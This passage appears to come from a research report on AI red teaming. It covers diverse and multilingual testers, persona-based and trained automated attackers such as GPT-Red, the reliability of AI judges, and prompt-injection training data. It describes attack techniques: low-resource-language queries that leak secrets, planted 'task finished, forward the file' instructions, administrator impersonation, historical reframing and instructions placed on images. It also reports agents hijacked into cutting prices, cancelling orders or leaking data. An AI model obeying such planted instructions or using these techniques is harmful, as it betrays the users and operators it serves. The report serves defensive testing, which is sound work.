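All four languages are well represented in training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less text need further study. In another Microsoft operation, testers used instructions in such a language as one step in an attack that eventually extracted private user data. Translation also doesn't settle what counts as harmful. A model may refuse the same request in Dutch and English and still repeat a prejudice that only people in one country would recognise.

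Before Singapore's 2024 red teaming exercise, experts from each participating country listed the biases that mattered most there. Indian experts added caste to the more familiar categories, and South Korean experts added physical appearance. Then 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, in English and in their own languages. They were told to write as ordinary users. They elicited 1,335 responses that trained reviewers accepted as biased, and 86.1 per cent of these took only one prompt.

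Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the accepted responses, and English prompts for 30.6 per cent. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' own language skills influenced the result. The percentages also don't show how often attempts succeeded in each language group, because they don't account for the number of attempts. If testers made 1,000 attempts in each group and succeeded 694 times in regional languages and 306 times in English, the safeguards were weaker in regional languages. But if they made 2,000 attempts in regional languages and 882 in English, the same numbers of successes would give a success rate of about 35 per cent in both.

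IMDA ran a second exercise in January 2026, this time to test whether applications would reveal data they should protect. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes seven tasks, which more than 80 participants from 14 countries attempted in English and regional languages. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the applications were far more secure in English than in local languages. In one of IMDA's examples, an application withstood 58 techniques over 1.09 hours in English, but revealed the secret immediately when the tester asked a simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia.

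That is one participant's experience with one application. IMDA also found that an application could protect its data on one attempt and reveal it on another in reply to the same prompt, so some of the difference may be luck. Still, the Khmer example and the Phi-3.5 test together suggest that companies should recruit testers for languages with little training data, and for cultural questions in any language, before paying people to repeat English refusal tests in Spanish.

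### Comparing what different groups find

To test the argument directly, researchers would give a varied team and a uniform team the same product and the same amount of time, then compare the failures each team found. None of the exercises described here did this, and there is little controlled evidence.

Anthropic's crowdworker study involved 324 people in the United States, but about 50 of them made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, so most of the data reflects far fewer points of view than the headcount suggests. Only 115 workers completed a demographic survey, of whom 82 per cent were white. Because Anthropic collected the data anonymously, Ganguli and colleagues could not examine whether people from different backgrounds made different attacks or were more successful.

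Some workers were much better at the task than others. Pay affected what people tried. Most workers earned a fixed amount per set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one template with a few words changed. A larger crowd working under those incentives might produce many more attacks but few new ideas.

STAR, short for "SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming", comes closest to a controlled comparison. In January 2024, its 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying to make it break a rule. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions named a group to target by race, gender or both. Members of that group made half of these attacks and other people made the rest. The researchers also had members of the group judge some conversations and outsiders judge others.

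| Comparison | Members of the targeted group | Others | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who got the chatbot to break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attackers who got it to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Judges who saw hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Judges who saw stereotyping | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Judges, both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. By the usual standard of 0.05, attackers from the targeted group were not clearly more or less successful than other attackers. Group membership did affect judging, mostly for hate speech.

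The study gives companies a reason to have members of affected groups evaluate answers, but little reason to expect more successful attacks from them. They may still have an advantage in attacking, since the gap for breaking any rule was six percentage points and a larger study might confirm it. The two groups could also find different failures even if they succeed equally often, but Weidinger and colleagues did not compare the content of the groups' attacks. All participants lived in the United States and worked in English.

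The study did show why it helps to be specific about who might be harmed. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the chatbot produced hateful or stereotyped content, but the combination did. The chatbot was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men, and a test that looked at race and gender separately would have missed this. The finding came from both the instructions, which told testers which combinations to target, and the mixed group of people who carried them out.

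Singapore's 2024 exercise allows a rough comparison between invited experts and a larger online group. After the event for 54 experts, 308 people from seven countries took part online. Reviewers accepted 60 per cent of the responses the experts flagged and 61 per cent of those the online participants flagged. On this measure, the experts were no better at recognising bias. However, they worked for half a day under supervision, while the online challenge ran for almost two weeks, so the figures are only suggestive.

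In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude with extra safeguards online and invited the public to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four succeeded on all eight, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. An earlier programme for invited testers had run for about two months without producing a universal jailbreak. Those testers faced a stricter prototype that also refused many harmless requests, so the wider crowd may not explain the difference in results. The contest is evidence that public testing can find serious failures, but it doesn't show which kinds of people find them.

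### Disagreement over what is harmful

A varied group will often disagree about whether the model has failed. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read 1,000 of the crowdworkers' conversations and rate how successful each attack was. They measured agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure.

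Part of this disagreement comes from confusion about instructions, which clearer rules could resolve. In the STAR study, people differed over whether a story containing stereotypes promotes them, and whether a warning at the end of an answer excuses the rest of it. Some blamed the tester when a chatbot complied only after repeated pressure.

Other disagreements reflect what people know. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, the kind of flattering generalisation that worked well in Singapore. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Each group saw problems that the other tended to overlook, which is stronger evidence for a mixed panel than if one group had simply been stricter.

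A majority vote can discard this information. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the judges and a company draws three at random for each conversation. The chance that at least two belong to the group is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. In the other 97 per cent of cases, outsiders can outvote the people the insult concerns.

Weidinger and colleagues dealt with this by choosing judges from the affected group and asking two of them to explain their ratings. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third person read both explanations and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three. They used medical professionals and fact-checkers in the same way for rules in those fields. Agreement was still moderate, at 0.50 on a similar statistic.

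Even when judges are matched to groups, two Black women may disagree about a joke as much as any two other people, and neither has authority to speak for other Black women. Matching gives relevant experience more weight, but the results remain judgements. A company must still write a policy on which disagreements should lead to a change in the product.

### Can simulated people take the place of real ones?

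Recruiting people from many backgrounds is slow and expensive, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple tried giving an AI attacker invented backgrounds. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites harmful requests in many styles. They added a persona, a short description of a person, and had a language model rewrite each request as that person might.

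Two of the personas were experts of a sort, a political strategist and a "historical revisionist", and two were ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. In other versions of the method, the program generated a new persona to suit each request. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, received them and judged whether they had worked. Each version produced 2,000 attacks.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. GPT-4o again wrote and judged the attacks.

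| Attacker | Success rate in 2025, GPT-4o only | Average success rate in 2026, six models |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus without a persona | 11% | 15.3% |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% |
| Political strategist | 18% | about 21% |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% |
| Newly invented experts | 23% | 22.3% |
| Newly invented ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% |

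The improvement of "up to 144.1%" reported in the 2025 paper comes from one persona tested against one model. Across six models, the same persona's advantage was 68 per cent, and the two fixed personas of ordinary users did worse than no persona.

The historical revisionist persona probably succeeded because it moved requests into the past, which was already a known way to get around refusals. Its success is therefore weak evidence for the value of a different point of view. Ordinary-user personas increased variety more. With newly invented ones, a score based on how seldom the attacks repeated each other's words rose from 0.592 to 0.670. That score measures only wording, so it can rise even if the attacks find no new kinds of failure.

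Neither paper claims that personas can replace people. The 2025 paper states that its method was not designed to imitate what real people with those identities would do, and both papers warn that the personas can be stereotypical. In a study reported in the 2026 paper, 11 industry practitioners wrote personas and edited the resulting attacks. One said that most of the attacks sounded like an outsider describing a group. A more basic limit is that a persona cannot give a language model a Cambodian tester's knowledge if the model has little information about Cambodia.

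Personas may be more useful as a source of ideas for human testers. The attacks that the program derived from practitioners' own descriptions surprised all 11 of them. Practitioners who edited the attacks more tended to succeed more often, while those who wrote more personas tended to succeed less often. Deng and colleagues treat these patterns as an idea for further research, because the study had so few people and all of them tried the methods in the same order. The patterns fit a division of labour in which a program suggests directions and a person decides which to pursue.

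### The strain on testers

Red teamers have to think of cruel or dangerous things to ask, then read the answers. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can lower productivity and cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups. The STAR results suggest that members of a targeted group should judge hate speech about it, but this means giving them the material most likely to hurt them.

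In 2022, Anthropic warned crowdworkers about the content and let them choose subjects they could tolerate. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour regardless of how much they finished, and they shared a chat channel with the researchers. In a survey, reviewers rated their feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), averaging 0.31 for upset and 1.73 for attentive. Some wrote that the work was fun.

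These answers are encouraging, but they support only limited conclusions. The survey was optional and produced 49 responses from 15 people, and anyone who found the work unbearable may have left before answering. The reviewers also worked with the material for a limited time. Bullwinkel and colleagues write about full-time professionals, who may see far more disturbing content, and recommend that teams let them step away when needed and provide mental-health support.

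Fiction may also give testers some distance. Practitioners in the 2026 persona study pushed harder when they wrote about an invented person than when they wrote as themselves. One said that writing "I" had felt too close. Deng and colleagues think this distance could protect testers, but they note that the further a persona is from the tester's life, the less it draws on what the tester knows.

### Bringing in universities and the public

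In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which formalised the company's search for outside expertise. Microsoft wrote that no single internal team can fully reproduce the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge that many of the most serious failures require.

Through EXTRA, Microsoft has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents to do their own AI safety research, with no conditions on the results. It is also building a network of specialists who can join its red-team operations when a test requires knowledge of a particular language, culture or type of attack. Only the network would directly change who tests Microsoft's products.

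The announcement doesn't give the size of the gifts, but two recipients do. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports a $25,000 gift to the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 laboratories received that much, the gifts totaled $450,000. A $25,000 gift might pay for part of a student's year or a modest study, but not for a permanent testing team in a new region.

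The recipients also vary in how far outside Microsoft they are. Tseng, who studies how technology affects safety in people's relationships and daily lives, came to the University of Washington from a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she had worked on the company's AI safety efforts. This does not make her research less valuable, and familiarity with the company may help her, but it means that the programme's geographical spread is a poor measure of how much its members' assumptions differ from Microsoft's.

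*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the New York research institute Data & Society, argues that the public, and not only experts, should help evaluate the harms of generative AI. It wants their role to go beyond testing systems that companies have already built. On this view, people affected by a product should help decide what counts as harm, because testers given a fixed list of forbidden outputs can only look for what somebody else thought of. Ahmad and colleagues partly agree. They write that developers need to do more to include public views when deciding how models should behave, which red teaming by invited experts does not accomplish.

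The list of biases drawn up in Singapore's preparatory workshops included caste and physical appearance because people from India and South Korea helped write it before testing began. Those people were academics and other specialists, however, and people who face caste discrimination might have written a different list.

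## Automation: what machines add to human testers

A doctor or a Khmer speaker can't test enough chatbots to cover everything that Microsoft reviews in a year. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the company's red team automated part of its work because Microsoft was building many more AI products and each could fail in more ways. Newer models handle images and sound and can act through other software. These changes made fully manual testing "impractical". People still plan and direct the team's operations, but programs now help them write prompts, run attacks and score the answers.

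### How an automated test runs

An automated test usually repeats a loop that begins with a human decision:

1. A person sets a goal, such as getting a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's address.
2. A program writes an input or alters an existing one.
3. The target system answers.
4. A scorer, often a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) or a general-purpose AI model, decides whether the answer meets the goal.
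5. The program uses the score, and often the answer itself, to choose its next input. It stops when it succeeds or runs out of tries.

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool, supplies parts for this loop that testers can combine as needed. Testers start from sets of prompts, and "converters" change a prompt's form, for example by encoding it. Attack strategies control the sequence of attempts, including attacks that take several conversation turns. Scorers assess the answers, which may be text or images. Testers can also add techniques that PyRIT lacks.

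PyRIT can use AI models to write variations of a prompt and to score the answers. It can also attack using versions of powerful models that lack the usual safety restrictions. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that such a tool can do harm as well as good. Anyone can download PyRIT, and its developers still maintain it. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists version 1.1.0, released in September 2026.

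### Replaying, varying and learning

The simplest automated method sends a prepared set of prompts and scores the answers, without using them to choose what to send next. This is cheap, and it makes versions of a product easy to compare because each one receives the same prompts. It is also very close to benchmarking. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that automated methods have blurred the line between benchmarking and red teaming.

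A program can do more by rephrasing, encoding or combining examples that people wrote. The personas that Deng and colleagues gave their AI attacker were one way of doing this. The attacks improve further if the program can use the target's responses. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes an experiment in which an AI attacker had a fixed number of queries to a target. The attacker succeeded more often when it received the result of each query before writing the next than when it made the same number of separate attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

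The most demanding method is to train a model to attack. After each round of attempts, training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attack that earned a reward. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes an early version. GPT-4T, a general-purpose model, proposed goals such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car, and a separate model learned to pursue them. Its reward depended on OpenAI's moderation models, on rules written for the particular goal, and on how much an attack differed from earlier ones. OpenAI added the reward for difference because automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that didn't work.

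GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is a much larger project of the same kind. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and used about as much computing power as OpenAI had recently used for the reward-training stage of its main products. In a typical exercise, GPT-Red receives a scenario, such as an assistant reading a user's email, and a goal, such as making the assistant leak simulated private data. It writes an attack, tries it on the assistant, examines the result and revises the attack, and only the final version counts. The assistants train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so GPT-Red has to keep finding attacks that work.

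This training improved on what GPT-5.5 could already do. The researchers gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not seen in training, and ran each model three times. The two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to solve harder ones. Constantin (2026) says in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house because it works too well to release.

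### The argument for automation

The case for adding automated testing rests on three premises:

1. There is more to test than people have time for.
2. The attacks that machines write resemble the ones that matter.
3. The scorer can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one.

If all three hold, automated testing should find important failures that people working alone would miss.

A program can run far more test conversations than a person can in the same time. Suppose a team wants to test an assistant for 20 kinds of harm, in 5 languages, with 10 attack techniques, repeating each combination 50 times because the answers vary. That makes 50,000 conversations. At two minutes each, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 42 weeks. A program running 100 conversations at once would finish in about 17 hours.

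Automation makes each test less work, but someone still has to decide which tests to run, because not all 50,000 conversations are worth having. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may be unable to read text in some encodings, so attacks that rely on those encodings would probably waste resources. They also found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family generally followed instructions better, which may make such models easier to jailbreak. A tester who knows these things can remove many useless combinations and spend more time on promising ones.

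### Do the attacks resemble real ones?

The second premise needs more qualification, because an attack that succeeds in a test can be useless to a real attacker. A program trained to earn a reward may earn it by changing something no outsider could reach. Wallace and colleagues therefore allowed GPT-Red to alter only one thing an outsider might control, such as a search result or a small group of unprotected files. It received no reward for an attack that broke the rules. In the jailbreak exercises, they also rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and merely asked for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new.

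GPT-Red also succeeded against a system in actual use. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, which talks to customers, changes prices and orders stock. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its assigned goals against the real agent: it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The test involved only one system, and an outside attacker might not have the simulation or the description of the system that GPT-Red had.

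Automated testing can also focus on attacks that few real attackers use. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on internet forums than attack strings that programs compute from a model's internals. In another of their case studies, a model that accepted both images and text usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when testers placed the instructions on an image. A program that varied only the text would have missed this weakness.

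The premise is weakest for failures nobody is trying to cause. GPT-Red earns rewards for getting a model to follow planted instructions or break a content rule, and neither reward would lead it to test whether a grieving user receives bad advice. A company could write a program that plays grieving users, but somebody would first have to think of the problem, and the scorer would have to recognise bad advice.

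### When the judge is wrong

Bullwinkel and colleagues find that AI judges work well for simple tasks, such as deciding whether an answer contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. They consider the judges less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where only experts can evaluate an answer accurately. For example, a general-purpose model can rate a dangerous answer about a drug dose as responsible.

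Even a fairly accurate judge can be wrong about most of the outputs it flags if harmful outputs are rare. Suppose a target produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1 per cent are harmful, and the judge catches 90 per cent of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It will flag 90 harmful outputs and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15 per cent of the 585 flagged outputs are harmful.

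The table shows how the same judge would do with targets that fail more often.

| Harmful outputs among 10,000 | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Share of flagged outputs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |

Even in the first row, the judge is a great help to a team looking for failures, because people can read 585 outputs instead of 10,000 and still find 90 of the 100 harmful ones. But it is badly misleading as a measure of how often the target fails, because it flags 5.85 per cent of outputs, almost six times the true failure rate.

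A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 1 per cent. But a small mistake in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. A team that believed the false-alarm rate was 4 per cent instead of 5 would get about 2.2 per cent, more than double the correct figure.

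Published checks of real judges found errors large enough to matter. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight scorers on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. People had labelled 48 of the responses (4.6 per cent) as successful attacks. The scorers' attack success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. The totals in the last column come from the paper's detailed error figures for four of the scorers.

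| Scorer | Successes missed, out of 48 | Other responses wrongly counted | Total counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of set phrases | 7 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 | 65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 35 | 45 | 58 |

The moderation tool's total of 58 is closer to the correct number than any of the other three totals, but only 13 of those 58 responses were successful attacks. Its false alarms partly offset the successful attacks it missed. A developer who used the flagged responses to decide what to repair would mostly have worked on the wrong ones.

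A judge's accuracy can also look better in a study than it would in use. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tests four scorers on 596 outputs that people had labelled. The best, a dedicated classifier, caught 97.4 per cent of the harmful outputs, and 83.5 per cent of the outputs it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that about 270 of the outputs were harmful and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the rest. If only 1 per cent of outputs were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 6 per cent of the flagged outputs would be harmful.

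The other three scorers in that study were general-purpose AI models. Their flags were usually right, but they caught only 6 to 65 per cent of the harmful outputs. All three were small, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best judges available in late 2026 perform. But it shows that a team can't assume a model judges well just because it gives sensible answers in conversation.

Judges also vary in accuracy on material labelled by specialists. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compares three AI judges with labels from two doctoral students in cybersecurity on 279 conversations. The judges scored 86, 66 and 62 per cent on F1, a measure that falls when a judge misses violations or raises false alarms. The students initially disagreed on some labels, so part of the difficulty lies in defining a violation. The paper estimates a false-alarm rate of about 12 per cent and a miss rate of about 15 per cent.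 At those rates, a target that really failed 1 per cent of the time would appear to fail almost 13 per cent of the time.

The judge's mistakes do more damage when its scores guide the attack. In the fifth step of the loop, an undeserved high score leads the program to keep pursuing a useless line of attack. If the attacker also learns from the scores, it may become good at producing answers that the judge wrongly scores highly.

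One remedy is to use several judges. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models and had five AI models from different companies recheck each apparent success. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of the five agreed that it was. By this standard, the best type of attack succeeded on 8.8 per cent of harmful goals against Fable 5.1, 8.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 5.0 per cent against Fable 5.

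If the five judges each had the error rates in the first example and their mistakes were unrelated, at least four of them would flag 92 per cent of harmful outputs and only about 3 in every 100,000 harmless ones. Real judges are unlikely to do so well, because models often misjudge the same answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, all eight scorers agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successful attacks. Disagreement between judges is therefore a good way to choose which responses people should read. In this case, reading about a tenth of the responses would have been enough to confirm most of the successful attacks.

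### People and machines against the same targets

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Dreadnode, a company that runs Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Most challenges involved getting a model to reveal a secret or misuse a connected tool. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked entirely by hand.

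The difference is large, but the study did not assign people to a method. People who write scripts to attack a chatbot probably know more about the subject, and care more about winning, than the average visitor. The researchers also had to infer who was using a script. They labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who typed three messages and left counted as a manual failure. AI judges helped classify the less obvious sessions, and Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that some sessions labelled automated were probably manual.

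Of the 347 cases the study classes as automated, 187 combined scripts with manual work. These hybrids succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for the fully automated cases. People may have turned to scripts only after a challenge proved difficult, so the gap does not show that human involvement made the scripts worse. Automated and manual sessions differed most clearly in volume, with an average of 472.5 attempts in an automated session and 8 in a manual one. People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for those who used automation, but easy challenges may explain some of that difference because they give people no reason to write a script.

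Dreadnode has a commercial interest in the result. Agent Security Index lists it as a seller of automated red-teaming platforms, and reported in November 2026 that Dreadnode had agreed to a deal, not yet closed, with the security company CrowdStrike.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) found that people outperformed an automated search. In a public competition with cash prizes, more than 500 participants tried to plant instructions that an AI agent would follow. The researchers also ran the search on 29 of the same scenarios, using a language model to repeatedly rewrite the most promising attacks. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent, using up to 800 queries for each.

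The researchers, who included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explain why this comparison understates the search's performance. Many people tried each scenario and a single success counted for all of them, while the search ran only once. Its results varied a good deal between runs, so several runs would probably have done better. The search was already competitive with individuals. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 per cent, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

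Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from another public competition, held in late 2025. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by AI models, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it had to write a single attack without trying it first. It did better when it could practise on the target, and GPT-Red did best, substantially outperforming the people. OpenAI built GPT-Red and ran the comparison. The researchers add that people might still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

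*Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of its completed safety goals, reports a stricter comparison, in which an automated system had to beat the best human submissions to a bug bounty. Such programmes pay outsiders for the flaws they find. The bounty ran from April to September 2026 and tested classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Hundreds of people had taken part in Anthropic's bounty programme. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

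This is the strongest evidence so far that machines can outperform a large group of people at finding jailbreaks. In February 2026, Anthropic was aiming to reach this goal by January 2027, with only "moderate confidence" that it would. But the 24 combinations share eight questions on one subject, so they aren't independent tests. Anthropic also judged the entries itself. Its short account omits how it scored them and what the computing cost, though the company has promised a longer one.

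### What people still do

When OpenAI and Microsoft described their methods in late 2024 and early 2025, both expected machines to produce attacks in bulk and people to provide most of the ideas. OpenAI wrote that automated methods excelled at generating attacks at scale but struggled to make them both successful and tactically varied. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted people to choose which risks to test, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm. They also wanted people to judge answers when doing so required specialist knowledge, cultural understanding or emotional intelligence.

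Many practitioners were then using automation less than the companies' papers might suggest. Of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automated help but did not rely on the tools available to them.

Newer models now do some of the work that the companies had reserved for people. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search that produced no strategy they recognised as completely new. GPT-Red later found a kind of attack new to OpenAI's researchers, although another group found it independently at about the same time. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) proposes that an AI agent run the whole test while a person concentrates on strategy. It cites AIRTBench, a 2025 benchmark of 70 red-teaming challenges, of which the best models solved up to 61 per cent.

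Automation changes red teaming most where the goal is clear and a program can check whether the attacker reached it, as with a stolen password or an unauthorised payment. In all the comparisons of people and machines, someone had already chosen the target and defined success. None tested whether a machine could examine a new product and recognise a danger its developers had not considered. Microsoft says benchmarks cannot replace this part of red teaming.

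Companies still pay for human attackers. In October 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported a new public contest offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. Microsoft announced its alliance of outside researchers and regional experts in the same month that OpenAI described GPT-Red. Gray Swan sells red teaming, so it has a reason to promote it, but the prize money suggests that human attackers are still useful despite automation.

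Expert judgement has been harder to automate than writing attacks. Oathout and colleagues still recommended in November 2026 that cybersecurity experts decide whether a program written by a tested model is dangerous. OpenAI predicted in 2024 that people would need more knowledge to judge answers as models became more capable. Automation can add to experts' workload by producing more answers to check. A specialist who needed ten minutes for each of the 585 outputs flagged in the example would take more than 97 hours to identify the 90 harmful ones.

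## Variety of attacks: different techniques or many copies of one

A specialist may spend two weeks reading answers and confirm 90 harmful ones that all come from the same trick. The developer would then learn about only one weakness, which is why companies recommend varied attacks. Attacks can vary in their wording, their technique, or the kind of attacker they represent, and a collection that varies in one of these ways may not vary in the others.

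### Wording, technique and attacker

Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to forward a private file. The attacker plants a message stating that the user's request is complete and that the next job is to forward the file. Swapping in synonyms or adding a paragraph about the weather changes the wording, but the technique is still to present the user's task as finished.

A technique is a way of getting the model to comply. Posing as the company's administrator is a different technique from falsely announcing that the task is finished, even if the two messages share most of their words. The difference matters to a developer because a model might learn to ignore such announcements and still obey someone posing as an administrator.

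Attackers range from casual users who type whatever comes to mind to specialists who may work on one product for weeks. Some only send text to the model, while others look for flaws in the whole system, as in an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues. An eavesdropper could use the lengths of the word fragments in an encrypted answer to reconstruct what it said. No prompt would have exposed this flaw, and only a safer way of transmitting the data could fix it.

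### Simple methods and whole systems

Much academic research on attacking AI uses attacks that compute gradients, which requires a lot of computing power and a level of access to the model that outsiders rarely have. In Microsoft's operations, basic techniques often worked as well, and sometimes better.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite research by Apruzzese and colleagues on web pages that imitate real companies to steal passwords. In 100 pages that had got past an AI detector, possibly by design, the methods included cropping, masking or stretching a logo. Such detectors are much simpler than a modern chatbot, and Microsoft hasn't published a count of which methods worked in its own tests, so the lesson is advice based on experience rather than a measured result.

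There is an economic reason to believe this lesson, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that jailbreaking most models is cheap, so attackers have little reason to pay for an expensive method. By the same reasoning, the lesson could stop being true if developers blocked the cheap methods, because a well-funded attacker would then have more reason to use the expensive ones.

Simple attacks can also do serious damage when combined. In the Microsoft operation that used a language with little training data, the testers first learned which internal functions the application could run. They then planted instructions that led it to write a program using those functions, and running the program extracted private data. The testers wrote all the planted text by hand, and the attack worked because they knew how the parts of the system fitted together.

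Microsoft advises testers to start from a possible harm and work back to the ways an attacker could cause it, which helps them find different kinds of attack. Suppose the harm is that a shop's chatbot reveals a customer's address. An attacker might pose as that customer, plant an instruction in a product review that the chatbot reads, or take advantage of the chatbot having more database access than it needs. Each route requires different techniques and skills. A tester who began with a favourite jailbreak might try many versions of the first route without ever testing the database access.

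### The larger collection that gave a weaker defence

Developers often train a model to resist the attacks that their red team found. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a red team that finds more successful prompt injections provides better training material.

RL-Hammer and PISmith are published tools that train an AI model to attack by rewarding it for success. In one comparison, both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, on 560 tasks. In each task, Qwen3-4B acted as an agent doing a job for a user, and the attacker tried to divert it with planted instructions. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282.

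The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying the planted instruction. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks that neither copy had encountered. One attack was static, and the other two were adaptive, with about 250 attempts per task. The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection in 11.

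He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method, in which the model learns to imitate the actions it took in runs without an attack.

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked out of 40, RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked out of 40, PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
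| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases. But Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test was small and deliberately hard. The researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often an attacker would succeed in general.

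### How much a gap of eight tasks shows

The gap between 19 and 11 is weak evidence by itself. If the two results came from separate samples of 40 tasks, the usual test would give

z = (0.475 − 0.275) ÷ √(0.375 × 0.625 × 2/40) ≈ 1.85

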